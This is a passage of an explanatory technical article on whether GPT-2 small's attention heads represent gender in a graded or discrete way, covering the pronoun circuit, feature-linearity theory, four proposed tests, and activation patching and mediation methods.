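# Graded and discrete representations of gender in the attention heads of language models

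## What an attention head does with gender, and what graded and discrete mean

An attention head is a unit of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It copies information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is processing. Some heads copy information about gender. If a sentence opens with "Mary", these heads supply the information the model needs to choose "she" over "he" several words later. The model represents this information as numbers. In a graded code, the model uses the size of these numbers, so a weakly feminine name has a weaker effect than "Mary". In a discrete code, the model uses only the category, so differences in size within a category have no effect.

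The usual test case is the gendered-pronoun task, which Chris Mathwin and colleagues set up in 2023 for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives two of its prompts. The model should continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" and "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" with "she". The main clue is the name, which comes near the start of the sentence, far from the missing pronoun.

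### From the name to the pronoun

GPT-2 small first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 768 numbers. That vector starts a running total, called the residual stream, at that position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every component reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back, and what it adds stays there unless a later component deletes it.

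The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The last piece of "isn't" carries no gender, so any information that makes "he" or "she" more likely as the next word must come through one or more of the 144 heads. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses the same reasoning in its search for gender-biased heads.

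After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. We can compare the two pronouns by the logit difference, "she" minus "he". At 0 they are equally likely, and at 2.7 "she" is about fifteen times as likely as "he". Because every component only adds to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum. The sum has one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original word vector, provided that a rescaling step, layer normalization, is treated as constant. So it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributes to "she".

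Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced how GPT-2 small uses the name to choose a pronoun. Heads are labelled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 10.9 is head 9 of layer 10. Head 0.4 and the first MLP process the name at its own position. Heads 4.3 and 6.0, at the word "is", attend back to the name and copy from it, and the MLP in layer 7 processes the result. Then heads 9.7 and 10.9, at the end of the sentence, attend to "is" and write the output that becomes the pronoun. On this route, these last two heads use what earlier components have left at "is" and take nothing directly from "Mary". By then, a strong clue and a weak one may no longer differ.

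### One head in two dimensions

A head does two jobs, and a separate matrix governs each. The QK (query-key) matrix decides where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) matrix decides what it writes. If $x_j$ is the residual stream vector at position $j$, the head at position $i$ writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

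Here $X$ stacks the vectors of all positions up to $i$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the head's internal vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers per position. The first represents gender, positive for feminine and negative for masculine. The second measures how closely the position is tied to the subject of the sentence. Let "Mary" be (0.8, 2), "athlete" (−0.2, 0), and the final position, where the head writes, (0, 1). Let the QK matrix ignore gender and score each word by multiplying its second number by the final position's second number. "Mary" then scores 1 × 2 = 2 and "athlete" scores 1 × 0 = 0. If we leave out the other words and the scaling factor, softmax turns those scores into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

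The weighted average of the two gender numbers is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × (−0.2) = 0.68. If the OV matrix doubles the gender number and drops the second number, the head writes (1.36, 0). If the unembedding matrix then adds the first number to the logit of "she" and subtracts it from the logit of "he", the head contributes 2.72 to the logit difference.

The 0.68 is the head's activation along the gender direction, meaning how far the mixed vector extends in that direction for this sentence. If we replace "Mary" with "Robin" and give "Robin" a gender number of 0.4, the activation falls to 0.33. If we instead keep "Mary" and set the second number at the final position to 0, both words score 0, each gets half the attention, and the activation falls to 0.30. A less feminine name and more evenly spread attention can therefore produce nearly the same activation.

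Real heads work the same way, but with more directions. Ahmad and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent input-output pairs, to write a head's output as a sum of terms. Each term is the product of a fixed strength, an activation, and a fixed direction. Only the activation depends on the text, and it is always computed from the attention-weighted mix.

### Three questions in one

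"Is gender graded or discrete?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does the activation take intermediate values, or does it fall into separate clumps?
- Do the values track how strongly the text indicates a gender?
- Does the model use the size of the activation, or only the category it falls into?

We can't answer any of these questions by noting that an activation is a real number, because nearly every quantity inside the network is a real number, including any that work as switches.

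Ahmad and colleagues measured the leading direction of head 10.9, which raises the scores of words such as "her" and "she". Its activation averages +0.652 on "she" prompts and −0.273 on "he" prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.04. The wide gap between these two tight groups could reflect a discrete representation, but it may come from the prompts, since a perfectly graded axis would produce the same picture if every prompt contained a name as clear-cut as "David" or "Mary".

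It is harder to tell whether the values track gender, because the spread within each group could come from the attention pattern, as in the two-dimensional example, or from any other difference between sentences. To isolate the effect of gender, a researcher has to vary only how strongly the text indicates it.

Whether a model uses the gender information it encodes is a causal question. A coordinate along a gender direction gives the side and the strength, but a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property out of the activations) shows only that the information is available, as the discussion of vectors in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes. The model may not use it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that, for most occupations, the output of models that take both images and text defaults to male even where their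 internal representations lean female. That result concerns internal states in general, not single heads, but a head could also encode gender information that the model doesn't use.

In GPT-2 small, a graded code can be mistaken for a discrete one, or the reverse, in two ways. A head in the middle of the network, such as 6.0, could write a finely graded number at "is", and the nonlinear step in a later MLP could turn it into something close to yes or no. A probe on the head would then find a graded code even though the pronoun depended on a discrete one. A late head such as 10.9 can seem to use a graded code whatever the model learned in training, because its output feeds almost straight into the logits, so doubling its activation roughly doubles its direct effect on the logit difference. In the toy example, going from "Mary" to "Robin" cuts the logit difference from 2.72 to 1.31 and the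 share of "she" in the two pronouns' combined probability from 94% to 79%, but the top-ranked pronoun stays the same.

A code is graded in the full sense only if the activation tracks the strength of the gender cue and the model uses that strength.

### Three layouts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties as directions. How gender is spread across directions is a separate question from whether the magnitude along them matters.

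The oldest layout is the two-ended axis, a single direction with "he" at one end and "she" at the other. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) found it in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A single direction accounted for most of the variance in the differences within ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" minus "he" and "female" minus "male". Positions along such an axis also match human ratings closely, and more closely for gender than for a concept like race, according to the survey *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (2021). This is evidence that word embeddings represent gender in a graded way, but it shows little about what an attention head does with them.

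A model could instead keep separate "he" and "she" features, each with its own activation, so that both can be on or both off. A single axis can't distinguish these cases, because it puts a sentence with no gender clue and a sentence with two clashing clues at the same point in the middle. Ahmad and colleagues favour separate features and describe distinct "he" and "she" directions that GPT-2 small activates selectively. Their numbers fit this imperfectly. A pure "she" feature should stay near zero on "he" prompts, but the activation in head 10.9 goes to −0.273, which lowers the score of "she", as a two-ended axis would. However, the measure includes a constant bias term, so the feature's resting point may not be zero, and the negative sign alone doesn't show which layout the model uses.

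In a feminine-marked code, the model represents feminine explicitly and treats masculine as the default. An early sign of this code came from an LSTM, an older type of network without such attention heads. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) reports that the LSTM adds a constant of 7.75 to the score of "he" and 6.09 to the score of "she". With no other evidence, this difference makes "he" about five times as likely, so the sentence has to supply enough feminine evidence to make "she" the more likely pronoun.

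Later work found similar results in other systems. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT language model from scratch. Information about male words was spread over many of the model's dimensions, while information about female words was concentrated in a few. They concluded that the two are not opposite poles of one dimension. When a sentence had a female subject and a profession that did not fit the stereotype, the vector for the profession was on the female side 83% of the time if the noun had a feminine suffix, and 9% of the time if it didn't.

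*Micro-experiment*, a small informal test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, compared the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Gender features accounted for 73.8% of the activation behind "woman" but only 28.8% of that behind "man". Pushing the female features slightly negative switched the output to "man", but pushing the male features much further in the same direction did not produce a female noun. In speech translation, *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports that hiding the most relevant 5% of the audio features turned more than 70% of the feminine terms still measurable into masculine ones. If masculine is the default when no cue indicates otherwise, hiding cues would not turn masculine terms into feminine ones.

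None of these four results isolates an attention head, so they make a feminine-marked code a serious candidate for GPT-2 small's heads without establishing it there. Nor does any of the layouts decide whether size matters. Each comes in both versions:

| Layout | Graded version | Discrete version |
|---|---|---|
| Two-ended axis | "Mary" at +0.8 pushes towards "she" twice as hard as "Robin" at +0.4 | Only the sign counts, so "Mary" and "Robin" have the same effect |
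| Separate "he" and "she" features | "Robin" activates both in part, and the balance sets the odds | Each feature is on or off, and "Robin" may switch on one, both or neither |
| Feminine-marked code | Each bit of feminine evidence eats into the head start of "he" | A single switch gives "she" when on and leaves "he" when off |

### What two labels hide

Most experiments sort gender into two classes before they measure anything. Ahmad and colleagues group their prompts by the correct pronoun and average within each group. Klein and colleagues label a profession female if women hold more than half of its jobs, and use only the sign of the profession's position on the gender direction. The gender-bias task in *Beyond Patching* (2026) still compares "he" with "she".

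Some analyses measure gender by degree and then reduce it to two categories. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gives each concept a continuous score, its average similarity to five female words minus its average similarity to five male words, and then labels it female or male depending on whether the score is above or below zero. Concepts on the female side average +0.073, but one scores only +0.003, and the nearest male concept scores −0.003. The check against stereotypes leaves out a further 21 gender-neutral concepts. The literature review in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) observes that linguists and social scientists have long treated gender as a matter of degree, while research on language technology has mostly treated it as binary.

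This loses the information needed to tell whether the representation is graded or discrete. Two groups of prompts give only two points on a plot of activation against gender, and a step and a slope can both pass through them.

Using two labels can also determine in advance what shape of representation a method finds. One common method subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) does for a different pair of concepts. This always gives one direction with two ends, whatever the model does internally. The training contrast also affects how many features a method finds. According to *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026), a method that learns from both classes as a pair finds one symmetric feature for a two-class concept, while a method that learns each class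 separately finds two.

A gender-neutral prompt would help by adding a third point of comparison. Conmy and colleagues used such prompts, of the form "That person is a really great friend, isn't", but to knock out parts of the network. If a head's activation on "that person" fell midway between its activations on "David" and "Mary", that would fit an axis with masculine and feminine ends. If it matched the activation on "David", the head would more likely be marking only the feminine.

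Adding more pronoun categories does little to show whether a head represents gender in a graded way. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) scores "he", "she" and "they" in ten models and finds two routes by which heads copy a pronoun. One retrieves an occupation together with its pronoun, and the other repeats the surface form of a recent pronoun. But each sentence in the study states its pronouns outright, and "they" is not a halfway point between "he" and "she". A test of grading needs inputs that differ in degree, such as names that parents give to girls 95, 70 or 50 percent of the time.

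## What theories of features predict about activation strength

The two-ended axis, the separate "he" and "she" features and the feminine-marked code all rest on the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a formula. If a model represents $n$ features, its internal vector for an input is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

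where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its activation for that input. At the word "Mary", $h$ might contain a gender direction multiplied by 0.8, plus other directions for being a first name or for opening a sentence. The formula works equally well whether activations can only be 0 or 1 or can take any value in between.

### Weak and strong forms, and the scaling claim

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished the weak hypothesis that networks represent some features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all their features this way. Smith thought the weak hypothesis was well supported and the strong one speculative.

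*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues also object that nobody can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature that failed. They propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. This matters for gender, where one group of researchers tested whether a direction turns "king" into "queen" and another looked for gender bias in sentences about a nurse. A gender direction in the last layer of LLaMA 2 is therefore weak evidence about head 10.9 of GPT-2 small. It is a further assumption that a head's singular directions line up with its features.

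Neither version covers size. The claim about size comes from Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second more important and split it into two properties. "Composition as Addition" means that when two features are present, their vectors add. "Intensity as Scaling" means that when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

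If the intensity of gender scales the length of its vector, a name that is half as feminine as "Mary" should produce a gender vector half as long. Olah adds that a constant bias can shift the zero point. This changes which measured value corresponds to half strength. For example, if the zero point of a "she" feature in head 10.9 is the head's average on "he" prompts, −0.273, and full strength is its average on "she" prompts, 0.652, then half strength is the midpoint, 0.19. If the zero point were 0, half strength would be 0.33.

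One reason to expect activation to scale with the degree of a property is that, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a neuron that compares its input with a template fires more when the match is better. But a better match need not mean more of the property, and the rest of the network may not use the difference in activation.

### Presence times strength

The experiments behind this theory use artificial data in which the researcher decides what the features are. A small network has to squeeze many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The value of each feature is a product:

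$$f = a \cdot b$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and $b$ is its strength, a random number between 0 and 1. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) generates its toy data this way, multiplying a random 0 or 1 by a uniform draw. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) does the same with strengths from 0 to 2.

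The activation $f$ combines a category $a$, whether the feature is present, with a quantity $b$, how strong it is. If $f$ is 0.8, the feature is present with strength 0.8. A later component that depends only on whether $f$ is above zero uses $a$ alone, while one that multiplies $f$ by a weight also uses $b$. The same activation can therefore be a discrete code for one component and a graded code for another.

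A network that stores only whether a feature is present can reconstruct most of that feature, even if the feature is graded by construction. Suppose that a feature is present in 10% of inputs (an invented figure), and that the network outputs 0.5, the average strength, whenever it is. The variance of $f$ is $0.1/3 - 0.1^2/4 = 0.0308$. Presence accounts for $0.1 \times 0.9/4 = 0.0225$ of that, or 73%, and strength for the other 27%. As the feature gets rarer, the share due to presence rises towards 75%. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the network has kept the strength.

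Toy models can't show that real features are graded, because the experimenter chooses the uniform spread of $b$. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead effectively fixes $b$ at 1, since its inputs record only whether each of 10,000 words appears in a passage.

When a toy model represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the feature directions overlap and each active feature slightly activates others. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference, but it also shrinks the real activations. For example, if the decoder subtracts 0.2 and sets negative results to zero, an activation of 0.8 becomes 0.6, 0.4 becomes 0.2, and 0.1 becomes 0. A weak gender cue could vanish this way while strong cues stay graded.

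Superposition also makes it harder to distinguish a two-ended axis from two separate features. The toy networks often place two features at opposite ends of one direction and use the nonlinearity to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues explain that a nonlinear decoder can read both almost perfectly if they are rarely active, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. "He" and "she" features that seldom occur together would suit this arrangement. Since a head's OV matrix is linear, a head reading from such a pair could pass on only the difference between them.

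### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Prieto and colleagues proposed names for the two kinds of feature:

- A representation has a **presence-coding** feature if a linear classifier can recover a yes-or-no variable from it, such as whether the current word is "cat".
- It has a **value-coding** feature if a linear function can recover a real number from it, such as an angle or a coordinate.

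To produce value-coding features, the researchers trained a small network to predict the direction from one city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous US cities. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. To check that the network used these coordinates, they removed parts of the city vectors. The network's accuracy was 97.9% with the full vectors, 93.2% when they kept only the coordinate directions, discarding over 90% of the dimensions, and 22.4% when they removed only the coordinate directions.

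This network outputs one of four quadrants, but the code behind that output is graded. Similarly, a language model that chooses between "he" and "she" could distinguish more than two values before it chooses.

Any value-coding feature also allows presence-coding, because a classifier can put a threshold on the value. If "Mary" has a value of 0.8, "Robin" 0.4 and "David" 0, a cut-off at 0.2 gives a perfect classifier for "possibly feminine". A successful classifier therefore doesn't rule out a value code. Both definitions concern only what someone can recover from the vector. Lee and colleagues call this the formation of a representation and distinguish it from its use, which takes an intervention to establish. The city experiment tested both formation and use. Here, a graded code means a value-coding feature whose value the model uses.

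Training puts some pressure on a language model to represent degrees of gender. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict the next word. Degrees of gender help with this prediction. If 70% of the relevant sentences about people named Robin continue with "she" and the rest with "he", the best prediction for "she" is 70%, which requires a logit difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. A name with a 95% share requires 2.94. This suggests that the model's output should be graded, but not that any particular head is graded.

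### What the size stands for

Beckmann and Queloz also warn against reading the size of every activation as the amount of a property. For a gradable property, such as redness or loudness, a larger activation may well mean more of it. For a property that doesn't come in degrees, or for an individual thing, they take the size to reflect how much evidence the input gives, or how salient the thing is. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, but it can activate weakly for similar bridges, so a weak activation doesn't mean that part of the bridge is present.

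An activation of 0.4 on "Robin" could mean at least three things. It could measure how feminine the name is, how likely it is that this Robin is a woman, or how prominent Robin's gender is in the sentence. In "my sister Robin", Robin is almost certainly a woman, so an activation that measures likelihood should rise to about the level of "Mary", while one that measures the femininity of the name should stay near 0.4. If a sentence about David mentions Mary only in passing, an activation that measures prominence should be lower than in a sentence about Mary, though her gender is equally clear in both.

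### From activation to odds

Even a perfectly graded activation can produce nearly categorical output, because the softmax function is exponential. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} = e^{\Delta}$$

If a head contributes $k\alpha$ to $\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is its activation and $k$ is a constant, it multiplies the odds by $e^{k\alpha}$. Adding a fixed amount to the activation therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and doubling the activation squares $e^{k\alpha}$.

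In the toy head described earlier, $k$ is 4, since an activation of 0.68 gave a logit difference of 2.72. The table covers this head and a stronger one with $k = 12$. The numbers are invented, and nothing else in the model favours either pronoun.

| Activation | Logit difference, $k=4$ | Odds of "she" to "he", $k=4$ | Probability of "she", $k=4$ | Probability of "she", $k=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
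| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 4 | 55 | 98% | 99.999% |

With $k = 4$, raising the activation from 0 to 0.5 adds 38 percentage points to the probability of "she", and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 10. With $k = 12$, every activation of 0.25 or more gives "she" a probability of at least 95%, so the probabilities alone would make the head look like a switch. The logit difference still rises linearly with activation, so researchers who want to know whether a head is graded should measure logits.

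Graded output doesn't imply graded heads either, because several discrete heads can produce it together. Suppose three heads each add either 1 or nothing to the logit difference, and switch on for names given to girls more than 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, respectively. Together they give "she" a probability of 50%, 73%, 88% or 95%, depending on the name, which looks like a graded response although no head represents degree.

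### Attention as a switch

The softmax in each attention head can sharpen differences in activation strength. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output is proportional to its input, so it passes on those differences. If the attention scores depend on the activation, a small difference in activation can produce a nearly all-or-nothing difference in output.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a switch of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, which makes the computation easier to follow. One model had to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. A head in an early layer averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and the size of the average encodes the depth of nesting. A later head uses this number to compute its attention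 scores. It also has a sink, a fixed position that absorbs attention when no other token scores highly. In a simple list, most of the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, the depth signal is strong enough to draw attention away from the sink, and the head writes a signal to close two brackets.

Attention weight can change sharply over a small range of activations. In an invented example where the score is 40 times the activation and the sink's score is 10, activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give attention weights of 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the weight about sevenfold, while going from 0.3 to 0.4 increases it by only about 13%.

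Gao and colleagues confirmed their account by using it to construct inputs that made the model fail. The depth signal is an average, so it shrinks as the list gets longer, and on long nested lists the model wrongly closed only one bracket. The same method also produced errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability. The size of an activation can thus depend on the length of the text as well as on the property it encodes. A gender head could work as a switch in the same way, but only if gender affects its attention scores.

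### Test 1: the shape of the distribution

These theories suggest four tests of whether a head's gender code is graded or discrete. The simplest is to plot the distribution of the head's activations over many inputs and see whether it has one peak or two.

Two humps in the distribution of activation strengths are weak evidence for a discrete code. The product $f = a \cdot b$ has graded strength but still gives a spike at zero and a separate spread of positive values. Testing only clear-cut names can narrow that spread into a second hump, as noted for head 10.9. A single hump doesn't prove that the code is graded, because interference from other features or changes in attention can fill the gap between two categories.

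The test is more useful if the inputs are evenly spread. Suppose a researcher uses 100 names, chosen so that the share of people with each name who are girls rises from 0% to 100% in equal steps. If the activations still cluster around 0 and 0.8, either the head or something before it has sorted the names into categories, but the plot doesn't show which.

### Test 2: tracking degree on ambiguous inputs

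The next test compares each activation with how strongly the input indicates a gender, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. Activation should change gradually with the strength of that evidence if the code is graded, and jump from one level to another if it is discrete.

Averaging can make a discrete head look graded. Suppose a head has an activation of 0.8 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and the percentage of sentences in which it is on matches the percentage of people with the name who are girls. Its average activation is then 0.40 for a 50% name, 0.56 for a 70% name, and 0.76 for a 95% name. The averages rise linearly with the share of girls, even though every activation is either 0 or 0.8. Researchers therefore have to look at individual activations to tell whether a head is discrete or graded.

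An activation that feeds directly into the logits should be proportional to the log-odds of a name's gender, not to the share of its bearers who have that gender. A name with a 95% share then needs about three and a half times the activation of a name with a 70% share, so a graph of activation against share will curve. Even a perfect fit shows only that the head encodes degree, and the model may not use that information.

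### Test 3: the dose-response curve

To test whether the model responds to how strong an activation is, a researcher can set the activation to a series of values and record the logit difference at each one. A straight line means that the rest of the network responds in proportion to changes in strength. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again suggests that the network treats the feature as either on or off.

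To tell a graded response from a discrete one, the curve has to show logits, because even a linear rise in logits can look like a switch when plotted as probability. Gao and colleagues shifted a signal for the type of quotation mark from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value, with a steering strength between 0 and 1, and the probability of a single quote rose steeply. A straight-line rise in the logit difference from −4 to +4 would also produce a steep curve, with probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88% at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

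The test is also more informative for an earlier head such as 6.0 than for 10.9, which feeds almost directly into the logits and so would give a nearly straight line in any case. If real text never produces an activation of 0.3, the response at 0.3 shows how the network can behave but not how it normally behaves.

### Test 4: replacing activations with their class mean

The last test removes the variation within each category. The researcher replaces every activation on a "she" prompt with the average for "she" prompts, does the same for "he" prompts, and checks whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the model wasn't using that variation on those inputs.

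Gao and colleagues did something similar to every unit in their circuits. They tried cut-offs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between a unit's lowest and highest activation, chose the best, and took the means of the activations above and below it as two starting values. They then gradually turned the unit into a step between those values, adjusting them as they went. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, although the results were noisy. Some units did not fit a two-value description. One had three distinct values, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, and the activations of others grew continuously through the text. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) train sparse dictionaries whose activations must all be 0 or 1.

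The result of replacing activations with their group mean depends on the inputs. On the usual gendered-pronoun prompts, the activations of head 10.9 vary so little within each group that the replacement has almost no effect, so the head would appear discrete even if its code were graded.

Whether replacing activations with their mean changes the result also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose four invented names all count as feminine, with activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the logit difference in favor of "she" is $k = 4$ times the activation. The probabilities of "she" are then 96%, 92%, 83% and 69%. Replacing each activation with the mean, 0.5, makes all four probabilities 88%. "She" is still the top choice every time, and the average logit difference is still 2.0. But if the original probabilities matched real usage, the average prediction loss rises from 0.38 to 0.43.

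A stricter version swaps activations at random between inputs of the same category, instead of using the mean. Gao and colleagues describe this as the proper standard, since values that mean the same thing should be interchangeable. They report that their circuits don't meet it for every task. For gender, the activation on "Robin" would replace the one on "Mary". With the same invented numbers, the chance of "she" for "Mary", whose activation is 0.8, would fall from 96% to 83%, which is too large a drop for a model that uses only the category.

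## Experiments that locate gender in particular heads

Before running any of these four tests, a researcher has to find a head that carries gender. In most searches, the researcher changes one part of the model while it is running and checks whether the pronoun changes.

### One pair of prompts, step by step

Take the prompt "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't" and the same prompt with "David". Only the name differs, so any difference in the pronoun must come from the name. Suppose that the logit difference, "she" minus "he", is +3 for Mary and −3 for David (invented numbers). Activation patching then takes four steps:

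1. Run the model on the David prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the Mary prompt and record the logit difference, +3.
3. Run the Mary prompt again, but replace the output of one head, say 10.9 at the final position, with the output saved from the David prompt. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference. If it is +1.5, the swap has covered 1.5 of the 6 points between the two prompts, or a quarter.

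Repeating steps 3 and 4 for all 144 heads gives a map of which ones matter for this pair.

Ablation removes a head's output, most simply by setting it to zero, but the head may never output zero on its own. If it adds roughly the same vector in every sentence and later components depend on that vector, zeroing the head causes damage unrelated to gender. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output, or its output on a neutral prompt such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't".

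Swapping in the head's output from the David prompt measures the contrast between feminine and masculine, while swapping in the neutral output measures the contrast between a gendered name and no cue. If the head marks only feminine names, the neutral swap should change the result a lot on the Mary prompt and very little on the David prompt. If it represents gender as an axis with feminine at one end and masculine at the other, the neutral swap should cause sizeable changes on both prompts.

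Causal mediation analysis puts these interventions into a framework from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the input as the drug and a model component as the aspirin. Their example starts from "The nurse said that", where the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. They define three effects:

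- The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- The direct effect is the change when the word becomes "man" but the chosen component keeps the value it had for "nurse".
- The indirect effect is the change when the word stays "nurse" but the component takes the value it would have had for "man". This is what patching measures.

A head's effect can look much smaller when measured by the ratio than by the logit difference. Suppose that patching one head doubles the ratio, from 0.14 to 0.28. The indirect effect is then 1, which is about 1% of the total effect. But the ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so doubling it shifts the logit difference by 0.69, which is 15% of the total shift of 4.55.

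Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* demonstrates this with a toy model in which two heads output $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and a later component computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head is on. When both are on, switching off one changes nothing, so each head looks irrelevant if tested alone. The automated search in that paper found only one of the two.

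How much patching a gender head changes the output depends partly on whether the rest of the network treats gender as graded. If a later MLP in GPT-2 small treats gender as on or off, patching one head alone could have no effect even if that head carries a strong gender signal. If the later layers instead pass gender on in proportion to its strength, the same patch would change the logits.

### Middle-layer heads and late heads

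Vig and colleagues were the first to use mediation analysis to look for gender bias in GPT-2. To study the attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring", which makes "she" the nurse, or "was screaming", which makes "she" the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the effect on GPT-2's predictions passed through each head.

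The experiments changed the attention weights from the last word, which set the words a head attends to, but not the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes. In GPT-2 small, the effects were strongest in the middle layers. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. A randomly initialized model showed no such pattern. The summed effects of separate interventions differed by at most 11.3% from the effect of intervening on all heads together, so these heads do not seem to duplicate each other the way heads in the toy model do.

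The effect that these heads share is small, however. Swapping the pronoun changed the ratio between the two continuations by 25% on average in GPT-2 small, compared with 7% in the untrained model.

Mathwin and colleagues found the 2023 pronoun circuit with a different kind of search, the ACDC algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with every connection between the model's components. Working back from the output, it replaces the value passed along each connection with the value from a comparison prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. They ran it on 100 sentences with gendered names, using "That person" sentences for comparison. The search tracked word positions separately, which let it find the two-step route through the word "is".

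In ordinary runs of the model, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is", which is consistent with this route. Path patching, which swaps only what one chosen component passes to another, also supported the importance of the route through "is".

MLPs matter more in this circuit than in the best-known GPT-2 circuit, the indirect-object circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". MLPs 3 and 5 are important at the name, MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming connections than any other component, and MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output. MLP 7 lies between the heads that read the name and the heads that write the pronoun, so a graded signal could become a discrete one there, but the circuit diagram doesn't show whether it does.

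Later in 2023, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* compared three search methods on GPT-2 small, using 5,083 sentences such as "The nurse said that". For each sentence it used a comparison prompt with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype of the profession. The methods were:

- mediation analysis, which patched each head's output separately and kept the ten with the largest effects
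- ACDC, which kept the connections that affected the gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns
- DiffMask+, which learned a number between 0 and 1 for each head, saying how much of its output to replace, so as to change the pronoun as much as possible with few replacements and little change to the rest of the output

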